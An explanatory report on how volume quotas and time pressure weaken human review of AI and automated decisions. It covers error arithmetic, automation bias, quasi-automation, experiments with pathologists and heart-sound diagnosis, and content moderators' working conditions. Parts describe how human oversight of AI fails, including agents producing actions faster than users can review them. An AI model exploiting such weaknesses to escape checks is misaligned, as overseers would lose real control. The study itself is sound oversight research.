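# Human review of AI decisions under machine-set quotas

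## How a quota changes what a human check can do

Content moderators in India routinely get about 1,500 posts to review in an eight-hour shift, which leaves about 19 seconds for each if they take no breaks. The 1,500 figure comes from the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), a summary of the interviews with 16 moderators behind *To let content be or not be*, by Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025). An algorithm or a user has already flagged each post as a possible problem, and the moderator decides what happens to it.

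In a human-in-the-loop system, a person (the reviewer) must check or approve a machine's output before it takes effect. Hospitals use this arrangement with software that reads scans, insurers with software that assesses claims, and programmers with AI systems that ask permission before changing a file. A reviewer works under a volume quota if they must clear a set number of items per hour or shift, or have a time limit for each one. As the time allowed per item shrinks, the check eventually stops catching errors and becomes a formality. When this happens depends on the work, the machine and what the organisation wanted the reviewer for.

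### Why a person is there

*Humans in the Loop*, a law-review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists nine reasons for involving a person in a decision, and accuracy is only one of them. The most obvious is correction. A person can catch a factual mistake, counter a bias in the data, or notice that a sound general recommendation does not fit the case at hand. For instance, a program might rate the risk of a treatment on the assumption that doctors can give blood if needed, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse it. But a reviewer may also be there to give reasons to the people a decision affects, protect their dignity, slow the process down, carry the liability, or preserve a job. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely say which of these roles they have in mind. Under a quota this omission matters a good deal, because the roles need very different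 amounts of time. A reviewer can take the blame for a decision in one second but needs longer to find a mistake in it.

Lawmakers have nonetheless relied heavily on human oversight. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government software. Policymakers hope to combine the consistency of a machine with the discretion of an official who can look at the individual case. Green found that they seldom cite evidence that reviewers can do the job, and concluded from the research that reviewers mostly cannot. Green also worries that requiring oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts the blame for its errors onto junior staff.

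Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to look for benefit fraud. As Crootof and colleagues recount, it charged people with fraud and began to take their wages and tax refunds without anyone checking. A later audit found that 93% of its findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer took part. Review may have prevented some false accusations, but it left many in place. The two sets of cases may also have differed from the start, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of review.

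### Where the pressure comes from

A volume quota limits the time a reviewer has for a check. Many reviewers also face an agreement target, which scores them on how closely their decisions match a machine's output or an auditor's answer, and so limits what they can safely conclude. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), an article for general readers by the researchers behind the Indian study, reports that employers expect decisions within seconds and at least 95% accuracy. Accuracy in such a target can only mean agreement with a reference answer, so the target's effect depends on where that answer comes from. If a careful auditor supplies it, the target rewards reviewers for catching errors, but if it is the machine's own output, every disagreement counts against them, including the justified ones.

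A queue can produce the same haste without a target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,500 items arrive each eight-hour shift and a careful check takes a minute. The reviewer clears 480 items per shift, so 1,020 are waiting after the first shift and 2,040 after the second. Eventually someone hires more reviewers, drops some checks or tells everyone to read faster. Another common response is triage, in which software sorts cases by urgency or suspicion before a person sees them. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, fill a queue especially fast. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents generate actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what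 they approve.

Quotas of this kind are often called machine-set, but the term is loose, because usually a manager chose the quota or a client's contract specified it, and software only measures and enforces it. *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report that the Aapti Institute wrote with the German development agency GIZ, looks at how software manages content moderators and the workers who label data for AI. The software assigns tasks one after another and measures speed and accuracy, and a poor score can trigger a warning or removal. Webcams and dashboards take over some of a supervisor's monitoring and feedback, but many people remain in the management structure. Some firms manage the work through online forms and group chats, with a daily production target. One expert told the researchers about a worker under strain who could still talk to a supervisor about a lighter load. A reviewer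 who wants a quota changed is therefore usually dealing with a system in which some person could change it.

### The arithmetic of review

Whether a check improves matters comes down to three quantities. Call the machine's error rate e. The catch rate, c, is the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects. A false override is a correct output that the reviewer wrongly changes, and f is the share of correct outputs that suffer this fate. After review, the errors that remain are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

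error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without review, the error rate would be e. So review helps only if the reviewer repairs more outputs than they spoil, that is, if e × c is larger than (1 − e) × f.

Human review can reduce errors by so little that rushing it leaves more errors than no review, as a hypothetical example shows. A machine that gets 5% of 10,000 outputs wrong makes 500 errors. A reviewer who catches and fixes 40% of them leaves 300. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 1% of the 9,500 correct outputs, that adds 95 errors, for a total of 395, or 3.95%. If haste then cuts the catch rate to 15% while the rate of false overrides stays the same, the reviewer leaves 425 errors and adds 95, for a total of 520, or 5.2%.

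| Reviewer (invented figures, e = 5%) | Catch rate | False overrides, share of correct outputs | Override rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40% | 1% | 2.95% | 3.95% |
| Hasty | 15% | 1% | 1.70% | 5.20% |
| Sparing | 34% | 0% | 1.70% | 3.30% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.00% |

The override rate in the table is the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes, rightly or wrongly. In the last row, c and f are both zero, and review adds only a signature to the outputs.

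With these figures the break-even catch rate is 19%. It rises steeply as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil. At a machine error rate of 1%, a reviewer who wrongly changes 1% of correct outputs has to catch 99% of the errors to break even. At error rates much below 1%, the same reviewer would make the results worse even by catching every error. A reviewer whose accuracy stays the same may therefore go from helping to doing harm as the software improves.

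The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they seldom are. A missed tumour does more harm than an unnecessary second scan. If a missed error does w times the damage of a false override, the test becomes whether w × e × c exceeds (1 − e) × f, and the hasty reviewer in the table is worth having once w passes about 1.3. A poor check can therefore be worth having in medicine, but not if it catches no errors.

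### Why haste lowers the catch rate

People who decide faster make more mistakes, a pattern psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces its first demonstration for choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that accuracy varied in an orderly way with the time they took. The leading account is that the mind gathers evidence in small, noisy samples and settles on an answer once the balance in its favour passes a threshold. A high threshold gives the noise time to average out. Someone in a hurry lowers the threshold, so they answer sooner and more often stop on a run of misleading samples. In the simple choice task of *Movement characteristics impact decision-making and vice versa*, the median participant was right 86% of the time in slow blocks and 71% in fast ones, though typical decision times differed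 by only about three-quarters of a second.

Checking a claim file or a long draft is more like a search. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models it with a formula from search theory. If there is an error and finding it takes k seconds on average, the chance of finding it within t seconds is 1 − exp(−t/k). If k is 20 seconds, again an invented figure, the moderator's 19.2 seconds gives a 62% chance of finding the error. Doubling the quota to 3,000 items lowers the chance to 38%, and halving it to 750 raises it to 85%. Each extra second adds less to the chance than the one before, so each second lost to a tighter quota does more harm when time is already short.

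A reviewer free to choose would spend longer checking decisions where errors were more likely or more serious. In Lijo's worked example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair if caught, and ten hours to sort out if missed. For a machine that errs 5% of the time, the formula puts the best checking time at just under nine minutes, enough to catch about 83% of the errors. A quota that allowed two minutes would catch 33%. These figures are theoretical, and some real errors are harder to find than others. Because a quota fixes only the average time, a reviewer can approve obvious cases quickly and spend the time saved on hard ones. That works if the hard cases look hard, but a case with a plausible mistake usually doesn't.

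### The pull of the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, and an experiment on mammograms has since found it even among very experienced radiologists, though more weakly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which the reviewer follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which the reviewer does nothing because the software raised no alarm.

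Haste and automation bias are separate problems, but they probably make each other worse. In terms of the threshold account, a suggestion starts the reviewer closer to accepting the machine's answer, and a reviewer with little time gathers little evidence against it. Lijo's model also predicts that someone who underestimates the machine's error rate will check faster and miss more errors. A small experiment with an AI model as the reviewer supported this prediction. Lijo told the reviewer that errors were a tenth as common in the drafts as they really were. It then checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft than when it was given the true rate, and it passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none before. This isn't direct evidence about people, but the mechanism doesn't depend on anything specific to machines.

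### Rare errors and hard errors

People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when they are looking for them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that established this. Searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Searchers who seldom meet targets miss more of them because they come to demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity had no significant effect on the ability to tell a target from its surroundings, but a large effect on the readiness to report one. Professionals were no less susceptible than novices. Demanding more evidence typically reduces false alarms too, so for a reviewer c and f fall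 together as the reviewer drifts toward approving everything.

The effect of rarity may be smaller than these studies suggest. Smaller studies reported more extreme results, which may point to publication bias. The effect was also stronger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, and few reviewers get that feedback at work. Time limits did not significantly change the effect, so it would be wrong to assume that a quota makes it worse. However, Caruso and colleagues suspect that the experiments with strict deadlines used easier images.

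Better software also tends to leave reviewers with errors that are harder to catch. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photographs that four commercial face-recognition systems had wrongly matched. Some of these false matches would get past only a lax setting, which wrongly matches up to one pair of strangers in a thousand, while others would get past a setting a hundred times stricter. The volunteers caught fewer of the false matches that had survived the stricter settings, because the faces looked more alike. Rarity cannot explain the difference, since nine of the twelve pairs that each volunteer saw were false matches. Neither can haste or automation bias, since there was no time limit and the volunteers did not see the software's verdict. At a real checkpoint with strict settings, a reviewer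 would face errors that are rarer as well as harder, with a line of travellers waiting.

### Quasi-automation

A rubber stamp is a review that approves nearly every decision and would do so even if the decisions were wrong. Ben Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls systems "quasi-automation" when they are effectively automatic, with a human added as a rubber stamp. One example is the driver of a partly self-driving car, who needs around ten seconds to take back basic control and 30 to 40 to regain adequate control, and so cannot prevent most of the accidents they will be held responsible for. Another is the border guard, who has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, according to the EU's border agency. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) make a closely related distinction between apparent and actual human involvement.

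Wagner argues that organisations build such systems partly for legal reasons. Rules for purely automated decisions stop applying once a person takes part, so a company can benefit from adding one even if that person never changes an outcome. Wagner proposes seven criteria for telling quasi-automation from real review. The first is time, and the less of it the reviewer has for the task, the more likely the system is to be quasi-automated. Poor qualifications, heavy personal liability and a lack of support for stressful work also suggest quasi-automation, as does a system that the reviewer must adapt to, rather than one adapted to the reviewer. The reviewer also needs all the relevant information and the authority to change the decision. Wagner adds that a reviewer with real authority should use it regularly, and treats very rare disagreement with the machine as a sign that something is wrong.

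That last test is the easiest to apply and the least reliable. An accurate machine gives a good reviewer little to change. The hasty and the sparing reviewer in the table above have the same override rate, 1.7%, though one makes the output worse and the other removes a third of its errors. An agreement target is also unreliable, even with a careful auditor. If the machine is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything will agree with the auditor on about 95% of a random sample, and so will meet a 95% accuracy target without reading the cases. Seeded test items can distinguish these reviewers. These are cases with known answers, placed in the queue to measure whether reviewers catch errors. With enough of them, including both right and wrong machine decisions, an organisation can estimate c and f directly. It can also identify a reviewer who approves everything, because that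 reviewer will approve the planted errors too.

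## Experiments on people checking AI advice under time pressure

Several research teams have tested whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI advice. They show people an AI's answer to a problem and set a time limit for some of the decisions. People under time pressure often rely more on the AI, but the effect can be small and is sometimes absent. Relying on the AI can also be the right choice when it is accurate and time is short.

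### Tumour estimates against a countdown

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Counting every cell takes too long for routine work, so pathologists judge by eye, and they often disagree.

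Each of the 28 participants judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with the AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in both rounds. The AI was a real program that was accurate on about half of the images and wrong by varying amounts on the rest.

The researchers measured reliance with a version of the "weight of advice", which is how far someone moves from their first answer towards the advice they receive:

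weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI's estimate is 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. They have moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI, so the weight is 0.5. The weight ranges from 0 for someone who ignores the AI to 1 for someone who adopts its estimate. The study's version gives the same result in cases like this one, but stays between 0 and 1 even when a person overshoots the advice or moves away from it.

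Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017, so a difference this large would be unlikely if the countdown had no effect). In the example, this difference would move the final answer from 29.6% to 30.8%. That shift of 1.2 percentage points is small compared with the participants' typical error, which was about 12 points even with the AI's help.

Even this small rise may be partly an artefact. Someone who ignored the AI completely would still rarely give the same estimate two weeks apart, and the formula counts some of that difference as reliance. If estimates vary more when people are rushed, measured reliance will rise even if nobody gives the AI's advice more weight.

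The AI made participants more accurate overall. Working alone, they were off by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI's help, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2 points. On average, participants were therefore more accurate with both the AI and the countdown than with neither.

Rosbach and colleagues measured how often wrong advice did real damage by checking whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements, about 7%, a participant whose unaided estimate was on the correct side moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Nineteen of these cases occurred with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make people accept wrong advice more often. Participants' estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown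 and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and so much variation between them, chance could easily explain the difference.

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. The researchers sorted participants into four bands, from under five years of experience to over 15. Each step up lowered reliance by 0.06, the same amount by which the countdown raised it. Lower reliance isn't always an advantage, because a specialist who trusts the AI less will also reject some of its good advice. Experience also doesn't give full protection, as the mammogram experiment showed.

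Rosbach and colleagues caution that pathologists normally hurry because many specimens are waiting, not because a clock is running on each one. Their countdown is a better model of a quota that sets a maximum time per item than of a daily total, which fixes only the average time.

### When hurry did little harm

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had online volunteers prescribe medicine to sick aliens. Volunteers saw each alien's symptoms and a set of logical rules, from which they could, with patience, work out the best medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In the timed condition, a clock showed a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien and turned red when the time ran out, but volunteers could keep working.

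In an experiment with 316 people, each participant worked for 20 minutes, either with clocks or without. Those who saw the AI's recommendation straight away followed its poor recommendations 41% of the time without clocks and 59% with them, a far larger effect than the one among the pathologists. Yet this group's average score, in which a second-best medicine earned half marks, fell only from 77% without clocks to 74% with them. The average for people without any AI fell from 66% to 51%. People with the AI and clocks therefore scored higher than people with neither, and took 41 seconds per alien instead of 86.

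The extra deference did little harm overall because most of the AI's recommendations were good. The AI gave poor recommendations for about 40% of the aliens, so an 18-point rise in following them meant that people accepted poor advice for about seven more aliens in every hundred. People caught at most 59% of the poor recommendations without time pressure and at most 41% with it, since not everyone who rejected one found the best medicine.

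In an earlier study of the same task with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the clocks on and off every five minutes. The clocks did not significantly raise reliance on poor recommendations. One reason may be that people kept hurrying after the clock disappeared, which made the timed and untimed blocks more alike. If the same thing happens at work, relaxing a quota might not immediately restore careful checking.

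Time pressure also made AI help more useful in a face-matching experiment. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants decided whether each pair showed the same person, saw the verdict of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The system's help raised their accuracy from about 68% to 80% when they had ten seconds, and from about 63% to 78% when they had two, a significantly larger gain.

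The participants in this experiment also changed their answers more often after the shortest viewing time, but they didn't accept significantly more of the system's errors. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to rule out a real effect. Hua and colleagues report no significant effects of time pressure in an earlier version of the experiment, which used easier faces.

| Experiment | Time pressure | Effect of poor AI advice, unhurried → hurried | Performance with AI | Performance alone |
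|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Ten-second countdown | Spoiled 7% → 7% of judgements | Off by 11.7 → 12.2 points | Off by 13.6 → 15.3 points |
| Swaroop and colleagues, clocks on and off | Suggested 60 seconds | People followed 51% → 56% of it | 74% → 72% | 58% → 59% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, separate groups | Suggested 60 seconds | People followed 41% → 59% of it | 77% → 74% | 66% → 51% |
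| Hua and colleagues | Ten → two seconds' viewing | Cut accuracy by 31% → 44% | 80% → 78% | 68% → 63% |

The face-matching participants would have done better still by always accepting the system's verdict. They knew how accurate it was, yet only 79% of their final answers were correct overall. The formula in the previous section implies that they wrongly changed at least 14% of its correct verdicts. Time pressure explains little of this, because they were much less accurate than the system even after ten seconds of viewing.

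Time pressure can make people rely on AI less. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Less time to reconsider usually lowered their reliance on the AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI support in medical emergencies, describes earlier work in which people with more time accepted more AI recommendations.

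A plausible explanation for the mixed results is that hurried people keep whichever answer is already in front of them. Changing an answer they have just given takes effort, and so does overriding the machine's answer when they see it first, as they do in many human-in-the-loop systems. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, software that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Its users see the software's assessment and then validate or modify it, and they agree with it 96.8% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show that they approve assessments without checking them, but time pressure would be most likely to lead to this in a system like RisCanvi.

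Time pressure can also lower the catch rate without changing how people treat the AI. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy was 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high, and more of the loss came from missed items than from false alarms. People were slightly less accurate with an automated aid than without one.

The alien and face-matching experiments suggest that time pressure can raise reliance on AI, especially when people see the AI's answer first, and that the resulting harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. Researchers sometimes treat the effect as more settled than this. *Offloading Score* (2026), which tests a new measure of reliance by giving people one hour or four for a coding task, cites these experiments among others and calls the evidence "robust".

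### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing techniques are meant to make people think before they accept a machine's answer. A common one has them commit to their own answer first. Swaroop and colleagues recount that Buçinca and colleagues found this reduced overreliance on AI. In the larger alien experiment, people under time pressure who decided first followed 44% of the poor recommendations, compared with 59% for those who saw the AI's answer straight away.

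However, deciding first took the hurried participants 55 seconds per alien instead of 41, or about 65 aliens an hour instead of 88, and their overall scores were no better. An organisation that set its quota by the faster method would leave reviewers no time for the safer method of deciding first. The extra time may help most on hard cases. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles, hurried people who tended to copy the AI scored 70% when they decided first and 55% when they didn't.

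Deciding first did not help doctors in a trial by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, then made it progressively worse. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. The researchers also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had gone wrong.

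The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. Half of them had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so the recordings had not become harder and fatigue is unlikely to explain the drop. Some participants were giving up correct answers to agree with a failing AI. In the last ten recordings, the final answers of those who decided first were 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The groups were too small to establish that deciding first does harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

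The results may differ from those of the alien experiment partly because people could not check their own answers as easily. Anyone could verify the answers to the alien puzzles from the rules on the screen. A faint heart murmur is harder to be sure about, and a doctor who has already decided may still think the AI detected something they missed. The participants' confidence in their own judgement fell before their trust in the AI did, so many may have blamed themselves for the disagreements.

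Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI was getting worse, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed. A reviewer can catch a single error by judging the case in front of them, but they have to keep track of many cases to notice a decline. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to do this, because they can monitor results across many patients.

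Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, so haste does not explain these failures. The trial therefore offers no direct evidence about quotas. It does suggest that more time may not be enough for reviewers to notice a failing machine. The researchers did not test time pressure, but they expect it to make oversight even harder.

A long record of good performance probably makes failure harder to notice. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully because it usually works. Schlicker and colleagues, citing Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of the subject, note that malfunctions are especially hard to detect when a system has previously performed flawlessly. In the heart-sound trial, the AI worked well for only ten recordings before it began to fail, whereas a hospital's software might work well for months.

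### Review without a quota

Removing a quota won't necessarily make human review useful if reviewers can make results worse even without one. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, many of them students at a technical university in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as family background and favourite subject. They could take a recommendation from a statistical model or another person, and knew the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

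People who had to submit the model's recommendation unchanged chose the model 66% of the time, and those who could adjust it chose the model seven percentage points more often. But being able to adjust the recommendation also made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points (p = 0.04). People were also more confident in the predictions they had been free to adjust.

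These reviewers adjusted 63% of the recommendations, so they were not rubber-stamping. But they were slightly less likely to change the recommendations with the largest errors (60%) than the others (64%), and when they did change a badly wrong one, they moved it less. This makes sense if the reviewers knew no more than the model, because neither could then predict which pupils would do far better than their profiles suggest. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that reviewers with more expertise or different information might do better.

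Better AI may also leave people with less to contribute. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Yale in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, either alone or with one of 13 AI models. Experts graded the results out of seven. On tasks that involved only analysis and writing, people averaged 3.52 alone and about 4.35 with AI, whether the model was weak or strong. The weaker models scored roughly 3.3 to 3.7 by themselves, so people improved on the models' work. The strongest scored between about 5 and 6, so people working with them did worse than the AI alone.

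Merali concludes that people actively degraded the best models' work. The arithmetic of review predicts this pattern for a reviewer of fixed skill. However, participants used the AI to help them do a task and were not given a finished answer to approve, so this was not a pure test of review. The AI's solo answers were also produced separately, so some participants may never have seen a draft that good. There was no quota, but each task paid a fixed sum plus a bonus for good work, which gave people a reason to stop once the work was good enough.

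Extra time does not reliably help either. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) had 52 people diagnose a made-up disease from pictures of block-like creatures, with advice from an AI that was wrong on 12 of the 40. Some participants believed that the disease was life-threatening and that mistakes could lose them a larger bonus. They took longer to decide but followed more of the AI's wrong advice. When the stakes were low, people who were initially right were more likely to stand by their answer against a wrong AI if they took longer. This advantage disappeared when the stakes were high. Johnson suggests that people under pressure who can't verify their own judgement may defer to the AI, perhaps because it lets them share the responsibility.

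### What short experiments leave out

Most of these experiments involved less than an hour of work. The alien task took 20 minutes and the face-matching experiment about 22, while the pathologists judged only ten images with both the AI and the countdown. The experiments therefore can't show how reviewers perform in the seventh hour of a shift or the sixth month of a job. Practice might help, since experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. But fatigue and boredom could reduce reviewers' attention, and Schlicker and colleagues warn that long reliance on accurate AI may erode the skills needed to challenge it.

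The AI in these experiments was also wrong far more often than most software an organisation would choose to use. Researchers need frequent errors to get enough data from a short session, but people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. A catch rate measured with an AI that is wrong 30% of the time is therefore probably too high for one that is wrong 1% of the time.

Participants also risked modest sums at most, such as the $15 fee and $15 bonus for a task in Merali's trial, while a reviewer at work may lose their job for falling behind or disagreeing too often. None of these experiments included an agreement target, which could change people's behaviour more than a countdown does. Participants also could not respond as workers do over time, by learning which cases auditors check, sharing shortcuts with colleagues or quitting.

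A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to different quotas for several months and plant test cases to measure how often they catch the AI's errors and how often they override correct advice. None of these teams ran such a test, so researchers have to infer the effects of working under quotas for months or years from workplaces, where the reviewers, machines and targets all differ at once.

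## Content moderators with seconds per post

Social media companies pay people to decide whether posts break their rules, and closely time and score their work. Newton (2019), in *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, reported that Facebook had more than 30,000 people working on safety and security by the end of 2018, about half of them content moderators. Many moderators worked for outside contractors, and that industry now also supplies people to rate chatbots' answers. Moderators have described in detail how quotas affect their work, but figures on how many mistakes quotas cause are much harder to find.

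### From flag to audit

A post usually enters a moderator's queue because a user reported it or it was flagged by a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories such as probable hate speech. *QUEST* (2021), a technical paper on Facebook's review queues, explains that software then routes each post according to factors such as the classifier's confidence and how fast the post is spreading. Facebook relied on people mainly for ambiguous posts, which computers classify less reliably.

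Newton described what happened next at an office in Phoenix, Arizona, that the contractor Cognizant ran for Facebook. A moderator named Miguel clicked a button and a post appeared. He decided whether it broke the rules and, if so, which one. He spent less than 30 seconds on each post and judged up to 400 a day. If he was unsure, he could raise his hand to ask a colleague who knew the policies better, but waiting for an answer used up his time.

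Miguel made about 1,500 decisions each week, and Facebook picked 50 or 60 of them at random to audit. Another Cognizant employee judged the same posts, and Facebook staff checked some of that employee's judgements. The audit determined Miguel's accuracy score. He could appeal against a mark he thought was wrong, which moderators called "getting the point back".

### The two scores

Miguel's managers tracked his speed and accuracy, and both measures are still standard in the industry. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for people who run this kind of work, calls the measure of speed "review time" or "handling time." It comes from the software's logs. The measure of accuracy, the quality rate, is the percentage of decisions that a second reviewer judges correct.

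Miguel officially had no quota, but managers asked him to explain himself when his daily count fell into the 200s, so in practice he had a target of about 300. Other moderators work much faster. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites an estimate by Barrett that moderators at the large platforms process 600 to 800 items a day. The Indian moderators whom Chatterjee and colleagues interviewed got through about as many posts in a shift as Miguel did in a week.

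| Moderators | Posts per day | Average time per post over eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 2019 (Newton) | 300–400 | 72–96 seconds |
| Large platforms (Barrett's estimate) | 600–800 | 36–48 seconds |
| India, 2025 (Chatterjee and colleagues) | 1,500 | 19 seconds |

These averages are upper limits, because breaks and policy updates also take time. The posts differ too. A moderator can judge a one-line comment faster than a ten-minute video, so the table doesn't show that the Indian moderators were four or five times as rushed as Miguel.

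Facebook's accuracy target for the Phoenix office was 95%. Suppose an auditor checks 50 of a moderator's decisions in a week. Two errors give a score of 96%, and three give 94%, so the moderator can afford two. A moderator who makes 1,500 decisions and is right 95% of the time makes 75 errors a week, nearly all of which the audit never sees. Whether the score lands above or below the target depends heavily on which 50 posts the auditor happens to draw:

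| Moderator's true rate of agreement with the auditor | Chance of scoring below 95% on 50 decisions |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1% |
| 97% | 19% |
| 95% | 46% |
| 90% | 89% |

A moderator who exactly meets the standard would therefore fail almost every other week. Averaging the scores over several months would remove much of this noise, but a moderator whose job is at risk may be fired before then. Newton reported that the Phoenix office usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s and had never held 95% for long. At another Cognizant office, in Tampa, the target was 98%, which allows one error in 50. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, a local news outlet, reported that the office regularly missed it.

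### Why the score rewards the expected answer

A moderator who can make so few errors has a strong reason to predict what the auditor will decide. For example, a post might quote a racist slur in order to condemn it. The moderator thinks the rules allow the post, but auditors have recently marked several like it as violations. Leaving it up may be correct, but removing it is safer for the moderator, because if the auditor samples the post, leaving it up will probably count as an error and use up half of the week's allowance.

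Miguel complained to Newton, "Accuracy is only judged by agreement." If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, he said, the decision counted as correct. But when he rightly removed a post under a different rule from the one the auditor chose, he lost the point. The rules came from several places, including public guidelines, a longer internal version and a feed of updates that sometimes contradicted each other. Six current and former employees told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated update appeared at the top of the feed.

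Agreement between moderators and auditors is still worth wanting, because a platform with thousands of moderators has to treat similar posts alike, and an auditor who knows the rules well will usually be right. The agreement score also identifies careless moderators, at least over time, but it can't reveal a mistake that the moderator and the auditor share.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, makes the same point about audits of automated moderation. The people who measure quality use the same rulebook, training and tools as the system they measure, so an error in the rulebook won't show up in the score. The paper also describes a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which sent a random 5–10% of its draft decisions for internal quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often cases later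 came back from appeal. Legal decisions are far longer than posts, but the result is a reason not to assume that an internal quality check improves the work.

### How moderators in India keep up

Chatterjee and colleagues interviewed the 16 Indian moderators and watched some of them work by screen share to learn how they coped with so little time per post. The posts came from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East, so the moderators often had to judge jokes, insults and politics from places they might never have visited.

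The moderators took quick cases first and left complicated ones waiting. A quota that counts every post equally encourages this, because a difficult post takes several times as long and earns no more credit. The moderators tended to spend the time they saved reviewing more easy posts rather than the hard ones.

The number of steps each action took also affected their decisions. Removing a post or ending a live stream took two steps, while "de-ranking" a post, which leaves it up but shows it to fewer people, took four. If each step takes two seconds, an invented but plausible figure, the two extra steps use a fifth of the time available for the post. A 28-year-old audio moderator told the researchers that she would never recommend de-ranking because it took too long. She skipped posts that called for it, so accounts impersonating other people, for example, often stayed fully visible until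 another moderator dealt with them.

The University of Queensland reports that moderators on some platforms took a different shortcut and were more likely to remove such posts altogether. The same awkward menu therefore led moderators to leave some posts alone and delete others when the right answer lay in between. They could make either mistake even when they understood the post.

Moderators also accepted the software's suggestions because it was faster. One used a tool that highlighted suspicious words in yellow, and her supervisor had told her to remove every highlighted word from profiles. Chatterjee and colleagues watched her delete them without considering the context. This is worse than automation bias, because her supervisor had in effect told her not to weigh the software's suggestions at all. The software also made independent judgement harder by often showing posts without the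 surrounding conversation. With that context, a person could have recognised a joke or a quotation, which is one of the main reasons to employ people for this work.

TSPA recommends highlighting keywords so that reviewers can quickly find the relevant part of a long text, and it also recommends keeping the number of steps low. A moderator with a minute to spare could use the highlighted words as a place to start reading, but when the moderator has 19 seconds and a supervisor who wants those words gone, the words determine the decision.

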